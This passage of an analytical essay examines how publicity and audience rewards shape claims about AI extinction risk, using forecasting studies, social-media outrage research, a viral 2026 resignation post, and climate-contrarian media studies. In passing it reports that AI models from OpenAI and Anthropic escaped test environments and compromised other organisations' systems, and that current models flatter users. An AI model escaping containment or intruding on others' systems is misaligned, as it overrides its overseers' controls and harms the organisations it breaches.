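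Bets this small also reveal little about beliefs. Commenting on Caplan's 2017 post, the economist Scott Sumner pointed out that the bet was just a loan, apart from the publicity. Caplan described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. Yudkowsky commented that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and that he made this one partly so that Caplan's luck would favor human survival. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the date.

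Greg Colbourn was open about wanting publicity from a larger bet, in which he took the pessimistic side. In the discussion under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, he said the signal the bet sent was important to him. He wanted to show how serious he was and thought a smaller sum would have less impact. But he was also risking 10,000 euros, which is some evidence that he meant what he said.

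Researchers have looked for ways to reward careful forecasts when the outcome is too distant or too terrible to wait for. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes ordinary forecasting tournaments as poorly suited to existential risk, where the stakes are extreme and feedback on accuracy is slow. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing forecasters with good records into two teams and asking each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer guesses earn larger prizes, which the organisers can pay straight away.

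The method relies on forecasters expecting the other team to work hard and reach a sensible answer. If they do, their own best estimate is also their best guess at the other team's answer. Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers they could check, randomly assigning forecasters to three groups. Forecasters using the method were as accurate as those rewarded for getting the answer right, and both groups were more accurate than the third, which had neither incentive.

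Reciprocal scoring's weakness is that it rewards agreement. If everyone expects everyone else to give a lazy answer, a lazy answer scores best. To counter this, Karger and colleagues suggest using forecasters who value their reputations for rigour, and making them explain their reasoning to teammates. If 100 commentators all believed the risk was 10%, and knew that the others did too, the method would produce 100 forecasts of 10%. Publicity would spread the same people across whatever positions the audience wanted, and few listeners choose a podcast for its guest's skill at predicting a panel's median.

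### Learning from likes

The forecasters in these models choose their positions deliberately. A real speaker could drift towards an extreme without planning to, by repeating whatever got a good response last time. Psychologists call this reinforcement learning.

*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) studied moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half of these users had tweeted about the Senate hearings on Brett Kavanaugh, a Supreme Court nominee accused of sexual assault. The other half, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane.

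The researchers trained a program to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. Its classifications matched human judgements about 75% of the time. They tested whether people expressed more outrage on the day after their outraged tweets had earned more likes and shares. They adjusted for how much each person tweeted, their number of followers, their outrage over the past week and the response to their other tweets.

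When the response to a user's outrage doubled, the user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. Someone who would otherwise have posted 40 outraged tweets would post about one more. Brady and colleagues argue that such small effects can add up over time, and could be larger for people with many followers, whose feedback can grow to far more than double. But the effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer. They may already have learned what their followers liked, so an established commentator might change little in response to another popular post.

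The result was also fairly specific to outrage. When the researchers repeated the analysis for negative tweets in general, they found a smaller effect among the politically engaged users and none among the others. They did not test fear, which they say needs more research.

These data can't prove that likes caused the outrage. A scandal that grows over two days could produce more likes on the first day and more anger on the second. Brady and colleagues therefore ran two experiments on a simulated Twitter, with 120 people in each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from their supposed new network. Then, in each of 30 rounds, they chose to post either an outraged or a neutral political tweet and saw how many likes it received. They could earn a bonus for collecting likes.

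In the first experiment, outraged tweets received more likes on average, and participants increasingly chose to post them, even if the tweets they had seen at the start were all neutral. In the second experiment, the researchers gave some participants more likes for neutral tweets, and these participants learned to post neutral ones.

The second experiment shows that feedback can teach restraint as well as anger, so a speaker on AI whose audience applauds careful estimates should become more careful. Feedback makes speakers more extreme only if their own audience rewards extremity, and their followers may want something quite different from what the general public wants.

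Participants in the experiments also had a financial reason to collect likes, and they chose between tweets that other people had written, so their choices don't show that they changed their minds. A commentator could learn to sound angrier about AI companies while still believing that the chance of extinction was 10%.

### Politicians under observation

Most Twitter users are private individuals, but the complaint about AI concerns public figures. *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) studied named members of Congress. The researchers used a program to score 1.3 million tweets from 2009 to 2019 for rudeness, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average score rose 23%, from 11.8 to 14.5.

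Rudeness could have risen because individual politicians became ruder (adjustment) or because rude newcomers replaced polite members (selection). Their analysis separates the two better than any research on AI commentators does. The score rose by 0.33 points a year overall, and by 0.23 points a year when the researchers allowed for lasting differences between politicians. Roughly 70% of the rise therefore seems to have come from politicians changing how they tweeted, although the comparison is imperfect because the researchers couldn't retrieve all the older tweets of the most active accounts.

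Frimer and colleagues then compared different periods within each politician's account. When rude tweets had a larger advantage in likes over polite ones in a politician's last 50 tweets, the next 50 tended to be ruder, even after adjusting for how rude the politician had already been. The same was true of retweets. The reward came before the change, but an escalating political fight could have caused both.

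Speeches on the floor of Congress, which don't come with a running count of likes, did not become ruder between 1995 and 2020. This fits the idea that feedback on Twitter made politicians ruder there, though they may just find it harder to insult someone in the same room.

The politicians may also have misread their feedback. Frimer and colleagues found that the more likes a tweet had, the less a separate panel of people liked it. Rude tweets spread further, so they could collect more likes in total even if a smaller share of readers approved. Matthew Feinberg, one of the researchers, concluded in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that incivility is a bad strategy for politicians, because it may catch people's attention but they don't want to hear more from the person. An AI commentator who judged a warning by its view count could make the same mistake.

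### Ng's account of escalation

The main testimony that something similar happens to people who warn about AI comes from Ng, who observed that early praise made some who started with mild warnings more alarmist. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he added that people then feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have already said, so some keep going in the same direction.

If Ng is right, the applause may matter most at the start, because a speaker who has built a career on one position would find it hard to back away from it even after the invitations stopped. The same pressure would apply to someone who has spent years telling audiences that the danger is science fiction.

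This is only Ng's account, and he did not name the people he had in mind, say how many there were, or say how many others had received praise without becoming more alarmist. He already believed that fears of extinction were unrealistic, which could have led him to attribute people's growing worry to flattery. AI systems also became much more capable in the same years, so he would have trouble telling whether praise or evidence had made people more worried.

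### The missing study of AI commentators

No published study appears to have followed individual AI commentators over time and tested whether attention changed what they said. In the nearest work, *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down the arguments that guests on Lex Fridman's podcast made about AI risk. One guest attributed talk of extinction to anxiety about status, and another compared it to a new religion, while six argued that complacency and denial were delaying work on safety. The paper does not measure how the guests' views changed after they became better known.

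Two other projects do each follow a single person, in both cases a sceptic of the AI industry. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) describes a collection of 2,218 testable claims from Marcus's newsletter between 2022 and 2026. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (Luu) examines the forecasts of a writer known for attacking the industry's finances. Both projects test whether the predictions came true, not whether readers' applause shaped them. But a researcher could use the Marcus collection to study the effect of applause, by scoring each of his posts for how extreme it was and checking whether he became more extreme after posts that brought him unusually many readers.

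A convincing study would include dozens of people with alarmed, moderate and dismissive views. It would record the probability, outcome and date in each public statement, since a speaker who moves from "catastrophe" to "extinction" at the same 10% has become more extreme. It would also need bursts of attention unrelated to new evidence, such as when a clip spreads two years after the interview. If speakers became more extreme after such bursts, while colleagues who had seen the same advances in AI did not, that would be good evidence that speakers adjust their claims in response to attention.

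So far the evidence consists only of single cases, and the best-known one does not fit Ng's account neatly. Yudkowsky was publicly worried about AI ending the world in January 2017, six years before his article in *Time*. When he made the bet with Caplan, he wrote that survival until 2030 had seemed to him, on a gut level, the most he could reasonably ask for. The publicity of 2023 therefore can't have created his fear. It may have made him more certain, and he already had devoted readers who could have encouraged him earlier. But his rise looks more like selection, in which a much larger audience found someone who had been giving a similar warning for years.

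## Why one resignation post reached far more people than earlier ones

Unlike Yudkowsky, Jacob Coxon had never publicly warned about AI before the post that made him famous. He announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in his first post on X, according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The post had over 150 million views by 10 September, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). Three days later, the blogger paddo put the figure at 169 million in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

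Comparing Coxon with people who left AI companies before him rules out fame and seniority as the reason his post reached more people. The comparison can't show how much his wording, his colleagues' agreement, the public mood, press planning or luck contributed, because several of these differed at once.

### Four departures

Lichtenberg supplies the view counts for the two earlier posts in this table.

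| Speaker and date | Standing | Wording | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | AI pioneer leaving Google, later a Nobel laureate | General AI may be much closer than he had thought | No comparable post; he spoke to *The New York Times* |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Senior safety researcher leaving OpenAI | Safety has "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Senior safety researcher leaving Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
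| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | 27-year-old who trained models at OpenAI, then for about four months at Anthropic | The companies are "gambling with our lives" | 169 million in five days |

These views count how many times the posts were displayed, which reporters often confuse with how many people saw them. Huamani (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. If each viewer accounted for three views on average, 100 million views would come from about 33 million people.

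Views also don't measure how strongly people reacted. Sharma's post had about 5,000 reposts, or one for every 200 views, while Coxon's had 164,000, or one for every 1,000. These rates don't prove that Sharma's words were more compelling, because Sharma's post probably stayed among people who already cared about AI safety, while Coxon's reached many who didn't. But they are no evidence that people who saw Coxon's post were unusually eager to share it.

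Other people had resigned with similar warnings. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, called the race to build human-level AI a "very risky gamble" in January 2025 and said no laboratory knew how to keep such systems working towards human goals (Fortune, 2025). Sharma also had to compete for attention, since Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent people who publicly quit OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI in the same week.

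### Was the claim more frightening?

Coxon named an outcome and a date, writing that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Leike had complained about priorities at OpenAI, and Sharma's two-page letter covered several "interconnected crises", of which AI was only one.

However, that sentence is in the third of his seven posts. The first post, which drew the 169 million views, accuses two named companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and acting irresponsibly. It doesn't mention extinction or a date. News reports repeated the more frightening sentence, which may have led people to the first post, but the 169 million views were not of the prediction itself.

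The prediction was also less extreme than it sounded. Coxon said "could", and he was describing what other people believed. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he told CNN current AI is not yet a threat to civilisation. His claim might still count as extreme because it included a date, but Yudkowsky has long made stronger claims to smaller audiences.

The earlier posts don't fit this explanation either. Sharma's "The world is in peril" is more alarming than Leike's complaint about shiny products, but Leike's post had six times as many views. And people who repeated the extinction claim often got little attention. Congressman Chris Deluzio quoted Hubinger's estimate, told readers to wake up and called the situation an emergency. His post had about 10,000 views when *What the Hell Happened This Week?* (Josh of Arc, 2026) reproduced it, while Hubinger's had 21.8 million.

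Coxon did not reveal any secrets either. Forlini complained that Coxon gave no specific examples, and the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon offered broad ideas and had not exposed wrongdoing at either company.

### Agreement from colleagues

Hubinger replied 83 minutes after Coxon's first post. He wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that the probability was a personal estimate, not a measurement or a company forecast. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon.

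Paddo thinks these replies made the post famous, because companies had stayed silent after earlier resignations. Axios reported that Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive". In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the replies more shocking than the resignation.

The replies can't have produced most of the views directly. When Josh of Arc copied the posts, Coxon's had 70 million views and Hubinger's had 21.8 million. Even if every view of Hubinger's post had led to one view of Coxon's, that would account for less than a third of Coxon's total. Hubinger may have had a larger indirect effect by giving reporters a number and a current employee to quote. But he may also have replied because the post was already spreading. X could help settle this by publishing how many views the post had before his reply and how quickly they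 were growing.

### A receptive public

Lichtenberg thinks timing best explains the post's wider reach. Polls showed little opposition to data centres when Leike resigned. Opposition became a majority view in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71% of Americans opposed having a data centre built near them. People who already resented AI companies over electricity bills may have been quicker to believe that the companies were reckless.

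Hostility to data centres does not seem to have been the main influence, because Sharma resigned just as public opinion was turning against them, yet his post reached far fewer people than Leike's. Hostility was greater still by September, so it may have helped Coxon, but the public also had a more direct reason to worry about losing control of AI. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, Coxon told *Wired* that his warning had spread mostly because of timing, and he pointed to these escapes.

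A warning from the same week suggests that timing alone doesn't explain the post's reach. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just cautioned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI. He was far more senior than Coxon and addressed the same anxious public, but Forlini thought that Coxon's message might be the first to break into the mainstream. Unlike Coxon, Pachocki had not resigned or accused his employer of gambling with people's lives.

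### Press planning and luck

*The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive story on Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, according to paddo, and three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked towards human-level AI, thinks effective altruists ran a practised campaign. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) cites a scholarship that Coxon reportedly received in 2022 from a foundation that funds the movement, though Goertzel calls the exact amount online gossip.

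If Goertzel is right about Coxon's past, Coxon probably feared AI before he worked on it. His fame would then be an example of selection, but that doesn't explain why the public discovered him and not someone else. People with something to announce often brief a newspaper first, and Hinton also announced his departure through one. In his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that Coxon coordinated with the press and suspects that he asked safety groups to amplify the post. But he thinks nobody involved expected it to spread so far.

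Luck could account for much of the gap, because small differences grow quickly when people pass a post on. Say that X first displays a post 100,000 times, and that every 100 displays lead to 90 more through replies and reposts. The displays add up to 100,000 + 90,000 + 81,000 + …, or 1 million in total. In general, if the post starts with *S* displays and each leads on average to *r* more, where *r* is below 1, the total is

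*S*/(1 − *r*)

If a post is first shown 100,000 times and every 100 displays lead to 90 more, it is shown 1 million times in total. If every 100 lead to 99 more, the total is 10 million, and at 99.9 it is 100 million. An 11% increase in how readily the post spreads, from 90 to 99.9, therefore multiplies its audience by 100. A dated prediction, a colleague's reply or a well-connected early reader could each account for part of that increase.

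There are too few cases to work out how much each factor contributed. Coxon's post differed from Leike's and Sharma's in its date, its support from serving staff and the state of public opinion, and any of these, alone or together, could explain its wider reach. None of the accounts shows how much press planning went into the two earlier posts. Because nobody can publish the same resignation twice and compare the results, luck would be hard to measure even with many more cases.

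### How belief can spread by repetition

The availability cascades that Kuran and Sunstein describe work like this:

1. Some people say publicly that a danger is serious.
2. Others hear them. The danger now comes to mind more easily, so it seems more likely.
3. Some of the listeners repeat the claim, because they believe it or because they don't want to seem ignorant or uncaring.
4. The next listeners hear more voices and take them as further evidence, although many of the speakers are repeating one another.

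The information cascade model covers the part of this process in which people learn from one another. In the model, people take turns saying whether a danger is real, and the odds are even at the start. Each person has a private clue that is right 60% of the time. The first two people say what their clues suggest. If both say the danger is real, the third should agree even if her own clue suggests otherwise, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after her should do the same, so the thousandth person to agree adds no information.

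If the danger is real, the first two people will both say so 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both deny it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Otherwise their clues cancel out and the next two people start over. So the crowd ends up right about 69% of the time (36/52) and wrong about 31%. A true warning is more likely to start a cascade than a false one, but after that both spread equally well, because people no longer rely on their own clues. Reassurance can spread the same way.

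Lichtenberg concludes that the size of Coxon's audience does not make his claim more credible than Sharma's or Hinton's. The replies from Anthropic staff are a different kind of evidence, because Hubinger and Marks work on AI safety and were reporting their own views. Paddo quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who called the episode a "preference cascade", in which people reveal a belief they had kept quiet once others reveal theirs. Such replies help show what staff believe, although colleagues also influence one another.

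### Public caution and private fear

Coxon says many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in public than in private, and they could have good reasons to. An employee who alarms customers may lose a promotion, a job or unvested shares. A researcher may lose the respect of colleagues who think talk of extinction is unscientific. An executive also has to consider investors and regulators, though staying silent can also bring penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, notes that they would have to disclose serious risks to investors.

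A simple model shows how such pressures could change a public estimate. Let *q* be the probability a speaker privately believes and *n* the one that seems respectable to the people whose opinion matters to them. The speaker dislikes straying from either, and chooses a public figure *x* to minimise

*h*(*x* − *q*)² + *c*(*x* − *n*)²

where *h* is how much the speaker cares about honesty and *c* is how much they care about fitting in. The best choice is the weighted average

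*x* = (*hq* + *cn*)/(*h* + *c*)

If someone privately believes the risk is 30%, the respectable estimate is 5%, and they weight the two equally, they will say 17.5%. But the same pressure can also raise the estimate people state. Someone who believes the risk is 5% but works among people who consider 30% respectable will also say 17.5%. Lambert thinks this is a real danger at the leading laboratories, where he says people work with "a religious energy" that distorts their judgement.

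Some evidence besides Coxon's own word supports his account. Lichtenberg says that Hinton left Google specifically to speak freely about risk. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned and that many staff at AI companies desperately want to slow down. Axios reporters spent months talking to dozens of people inside OpenAI and Anthropic, who sounded increasingly frightened, before publishing *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. By Nolan's count, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow automated AI development, and signing with hundreds of colleagues is safer than speaking alone.

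This is good evidence that fear is common inside the companies, but weaker evidence that people hide it. Amodei had already made his 25% estimate public, and the journalist Derek Thompson wrote that many leaders at the laboratories express their beliefs both on and off the record. Coxon told *Time* that anyone who doubted him could look at the chief executives' public statements. To test whether staff soften their views in public, a researcher could ask them for anonymous estimates and compare these with public statements by the same people or people in similar jobs.

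### The charge of marketing

Axios reported that many people read Hubinger's reply as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. In Jacobin, Seymour accused AI insiders in general of fear marketing.

Coxon answered that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's value. According to Axios' *Scoop*, he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He did still own shares in OpenAI, and he told *Wired* he might go on to produce independent commentary on AI, for which fame would be useful. But his proposals would be strange advertising, because he asked other researchers to reconsider their work and said a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary.

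Coxon's answer doesn't cover the company he left. Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Amodei had just published an essay calling for slower progress but, as paddo notes, not for a halt to training. A company that feared its own technology but thought its rivals were more dangerous would behave this way, and so would one that wanted to look both powerful and responsible.

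### What followed

Politicians reacted within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had tried to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell". A former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The Pentagon rejected the warning, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that Cruz was now sponsoring a bill with Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune. The bill would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that pose a catastrophic risk. According to the article, lawmakers listened because of Hubinger's confirmation. It also reports that members of one recent Congress introduced more than 150 AI bills and passed none, so a new bill is weak evidence of lasting influence.

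The post's new views fell quickly, from about 150 million in its first two days to about 19 million in the next two and a half, a drop of roughly 90% in the hourly rate. The political argument lasted longer. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI, which had not become law by early December. In November, Casar made a narrower ban on self-improving AI a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December, as Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). But he had proposed his ban before Coxon resigned, and would probably have kept campaigning for it anyway.

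## Rewards for confident dismissal

If audiences reward certainty about an AI catastrophe, they may also reward certainty that it won't happen. Coxon's post gave his opponents something to write about. By the next day, Newport had published two essays in reply, the second titled *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. Within a week, Mark (2026), in *AI doom warning is vague and non-specific, don’t fall for it*, had reposted an interview in which Ed Zitron, whose newsletter attacks the AI industry, discussed "exaggerated" extinction claims.

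### Three ways to dismiss the danger

A confident dismissal can rest on the claim that AI is too limited to cause a catastrophe, that capable AI would be safe, or that the warnings are marketing. Some people who make one of these claims reject another.

Newport wrote that "Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI" because nobody knows how to build such machines and enlarging today's language models won't be nearly enough. The companies usually answer that their models will design better versions of themselves, which he sees as a way to avoid the technical details. He expresses no doubt about his conclusion, but he does expect other harm. He blames the pursuit of superintelligence for reckless experiments, such as the OpenAI tests behind the summer's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

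Zitron is more scornful. In *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (2026), he concedes that language models can speed up small pieces of work. But when he imagines a reader asking what AI could do in a year, he answers, "the same thing, I guess?"

Mohamed El Louadi, of the University of Tunis, comes close to arguing that capable AI would be safe. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, he wrote that catastrophic failure rates had "fallen by orders of magnitude year after year" thanks to standard techniques. He thinks this contradicts the idea that sufficiently capable AI systems are impossible to control. He also points out that current models flatter their users, which looks more like excessive deference than hostility. But he gives no figures for the fall in failure rates, and a trend in today's systems may not continue in much more capable ones. Less than a year later, Anthropic's models had escaped from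 test environments and compromised at least three organisations, as the technology journalist Casey Newton noted in *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026).

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, treats the warnings as a business strategy. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by calling for more research, but Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies talk about future dangers, so that present ones seem small and only the companies seem able to control the technology. His evidence is mostly about timing. In 2023, European politicians were negotiating a law on discrimination, deepfakes and other documented problems when executives began to warn about the end of civilisation. He doubts the executives agreed on this in a secret meeting, and thinks they more likely saw that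 the story worked and kept telling it.

Some people who see a marketing benefit in the warnings still think the warnings are sincere. The law professor Ryan Calo wrote in Undark in 2023 that "doomsaying is great marketing", but he thought most signatories of that year's extinction statement were genuinely worried. The more Newport talks to people connected with the companies, the more he believes that faith in superintelligence drives their behaviour. Coxon expected to be accused of marketing and wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" in the same post as his prediction about the end of the decade. That post had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it.

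Gary Marcus wrote that AI is not going to kill all humans, but he is not a confident dismisser, because he takes the technology's dangers seriously. He expects powerful AI to arrive eventually, probably by some route other than today's language models. He also wants a dedicated regulator and says nobody can guarantee that a given system will be honest or harmless.

### What sceptics gain

Zitron has the best-documented audience, and it more than doubled in under two years. Around the end of 2024, he reported over 49,250 subscribers in *thank you*, on Where's Your Ed At. A later *Wired* profile, quoted in Tsai's *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (2026), put the number above 80,000, and by August 2026 it was close to 115,000.

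He now makes a living from this attention, through a podcast and the paid edition of his newsletter. The newsletter began as a hobby alongside his public relations work, and it led a podcast company to recruit him. The paid edition costs $70 a year. If 5% of the newsletter's subscribers paid that, it would bring in about $400,000 a year before costs.

Zitron also became a "go-to source for AI naysaying", according to the *Wired* profile, and programmes such as Slate's technology podcast booked him to discuss the AI bubble. On the Media's *Brooke Talks AI With Ed Zitron* was about the threat that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, posed to American firms. The profile's author, Tommy Craggs, attributes Zitron's prominence to his aggrieved style as well as the amount he writes. Craggs asked Zitron whether he had lost public relations clients because of his attacks on the AI industry, and Zitron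 said he hadn't.

This is good evidence that scorn for AI can be rewarded, but weaker evidence that denying the risk of extinction is. Zitron writes mainly about the industry's finances and the usefulness of its products. Someone could subscribe because they own Nvidia shares or hate the chatbot their employer makes them use, and have no opinion about extinction. Public interest in AI also grew in these years, so newsletters with other views may have grown as fast.

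Other sceptics describe penalties. Disconnect argues in *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* that public discussion often excludes critics of technology until the harm is too obvious to ignore, and that some suffer severe career damage. If that is right, a list of successful sceptics leaves out people who lost work for holding similar views, just as a list of famous doomers leaves out those who never found an audience.

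An AI company has no reason to fund someone who calls its product useless or its warnings a trick. But it benefits if customers and legislators believe that AI will be both powerful and safe, and it can pay influencers to encourage that belief. People who call AI useless depend more on readers who dislike the industry, and some attract many. *AI Snake Oil* reported early sales similar to those of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

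Subscribers and bookings don't necessarily bring political influence. To learn whether dismissal also leads to invitations to testify, a researcher could list the witnesses at legislative hearings on AI and record what each had previously said about catastrophic risk.

### Why warnings create demand for sceptics

Journalists traditionally balance a contested claim with someone who disputes it. When an AI researcher predicts extinction, a producer following this habit needs a second guest, preferably one who is available that day and will disagree clearly. The few people well known for disagreeing can expect a call whenever a warning makes the news. Their regular audiences may also want to hear their response. One of Newport's readers commented that whenever something wild happened, they wondered what he thought about it.

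Warnings and dismissals compete for attention, but they also help each other get it. When extinction is widely discussed, people who think the idea is nonsense get more attention too. In the publicity model of economic forecasting, predictions also spread in both directions. Booking opposing guests together adds another reason for this spread, because each extreme guest makes the other more useful to the producer.

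A moderate guest is less useful to a producer who wants the widest disagreement. Suppose the producer can choose two of three researchers, who put the risk of catastrophe at 90%, 10% and 0%. The pessimist and the sceptic are 90 points apart, while the moderate is 80 points from the pessimist and 10 from the sceptic. The producer will therefore leave out the moderate if the other two are free, even if a hundred other researchers share the moderate's view.

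The security researcher Michał Zalewski, whom Luu quotes in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, thinks attention works this way in general. He says nobody gets many podcast or television appearances by arguing that AI has some merit and is also somewhat overhyped. He thinks a nuanced position gets no reaction at best and "scorn from both sides" at worst, while a provocative one gets likes, which encourage the speaker to go further until the opinion becomes a personal brand. His example is Zitron, but the process resembles Ng's account of how praise makes people more alarmist.

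Zalewski was offering an opinion, and Marcus is a partial counterexample. He attacks both the doomers and the companies, expects AI to improve, and still gets interviewed by outlets such as *The Wall Street Journal*. But he criticizes current AI forcefully, so his success doesn't show that a hesitant speaker would do as well. Luu describes another AI critic, who writes as whitequark, as well reasoned but with a far smaller audience than Zitron.

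### Climate contrarians in the news

The best measurements of how much attention dissenters receive come from climate science. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) compared 386 people who publicly opposed the scientific consensus on climate change, whom it called "contrarians", with 386 climate scientists. The contrarians came from three public sources: speakers at conferences that reject the consensus, lead authors on a report that rejects it, and a website's database of deniers. The scientists were the most cited authors among roughly 200,000 research papers.

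The researchers then counted how often each person's name appeared in about 100,000 English-language articles on climate change published up to 2016. They repeated the count for 30 mainstream outlets. They also repeated it to compare the 224 contrarians who had published any climate research with the 224 most cited scientists.

| People compared | Outlets | Articles naming contrarians | Articles naming scientists | Difference |
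|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386 in each group | All | 26,072 | 17,530 | 49% more for contrarians |
| 386 in each group | 30 mainstream | 2,482 | 2,463 | 0.8% more for contrarians |
| 224 published people in each group | All | 16,670 | 15,896 | 5% more for contrarians |
| 224 published people in each group | 30 mainstream | 1,619 | 2,235 | 38% more for scientists |

(The paper gives the third difference as 1%, but its counts imply about 5%.)

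The contrarians' large advantage came from blogs and smaller websites, and from people who had published no climate research. In mainstream outlets, the two groups were almost equally visible, and published scientists were much more visible than published contrarians. But the 224 scientists also had far more expertise, with 7.6 times as many citations as the published contrarians. Relative to the number of papers they had written, the average contrarian appeared in about 15 times as many articles as the average scientist.

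Petersen and colleagues suggest that the near equality in mainstream outlets may reflect reporters' wish for balance. Communication researchers call the result "false balance" when it makes a small minority of experts look like half of them. But reporters rarely seem to have put the two sides in the same article. In a closer analysis of 2,256 articles from six large news organisations, only about 7% of each outlet's articles named people from both groups, except at *The Wall Street Journal*, where 12% did. The true share could be higher, because a reporter might have quoted a contrarian or scientist who was not on either list. Even so, the figure is a reason not to assume that most contrarians owe their fame to being paired with scientists.

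The study does not show that becoming a contrarian makes a scientist more famous. In an *Addendum* (2020), Petersen, Vincent and Westerling said they had not tried to measure that effect. They chose one group for its public opposition and the other for its citations, so a difference in publicity was to be expected. The contrarians also included politicians and business people, who may appear in the news for other reasons. The main counts include articles regardless of tone, so an article that ridicules someone adds as much to their visibility as one that praises them.

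A more recent study, *Mapping Emerging Climate Misinformation Playbooks in the Global South* (Locatelli, Dong and colleagues, 2026), found that "new denial" of climate change drew more engagement than "old denial" on Brazilian YouTube. Old denial rejects the idea that humans are warming the planet. New denial mostly accepts that the climate is changing but plays down the harm, or attacks the proposed solutions and the people who support them. The study used a language model to classify 226,775 videos from 2019 to 2025. New denial also came from a wider range of channels, including traditional news outlets, whose existing audiences may explain part of the difference in engagement.

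If the same holds for AI, a sceptic might get more attention by attacking the motives of people who warn of extinction than by denying that AI could be dangerous. That would fit the evidence from Upworthy that readers like stories that blame an opposing group. But this is a guess based on evidence about another subject in another country.

### Where the climate comparison breaks down

Petersen and colleagues could call equal visibility disproportionate because climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are changing the climate. In research they cite, only 2% to 3% of climate researchers were unconvinced. Half the coverage is about 17 times the proportional share for a view held by 3% of experts, but only 1.25 times for a view held by 40%.

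Experts are far more divided about AI extinction than about the causes of global warming. Even pioneers such as Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether extinction is a serious possibility. A programme that invites one expert from each side may therefore reflect a real division, whereas the same format would give a false impression of division about the causes of global warming. Scientists can also already measure the changes at issue in the climate dispute, but nobody has yet built the AI systems that the extinction dispute is about.

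The climate study also had only one group of dissenters, while the AI debate has at least two. People who are certain of extinction and people who are certain that AI is harmless may both be far from the typical expert's view. A similar study of AI would therefore need three groups, and would have to count how often outlets name researchers who think catastrophe is possible but unlikely.

### Posts about AI and layoffs

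One recent study appears to show that optimists have a large advantage on X. Bose (2026), in *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X*, compared posts from two groups of ten accounts in May 2026. The "capital" group included Altman, Sundar Pichai of Google and other executives, investors and researchers who emphasise the benefits of AI. The "labour" group emphasised job losses, but it consisted mostly of journalists, analysts and technology critics, not laid-off workers. Bose gave each post an amplification score:

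likes + 2 × reposts + 1.5 × quotes

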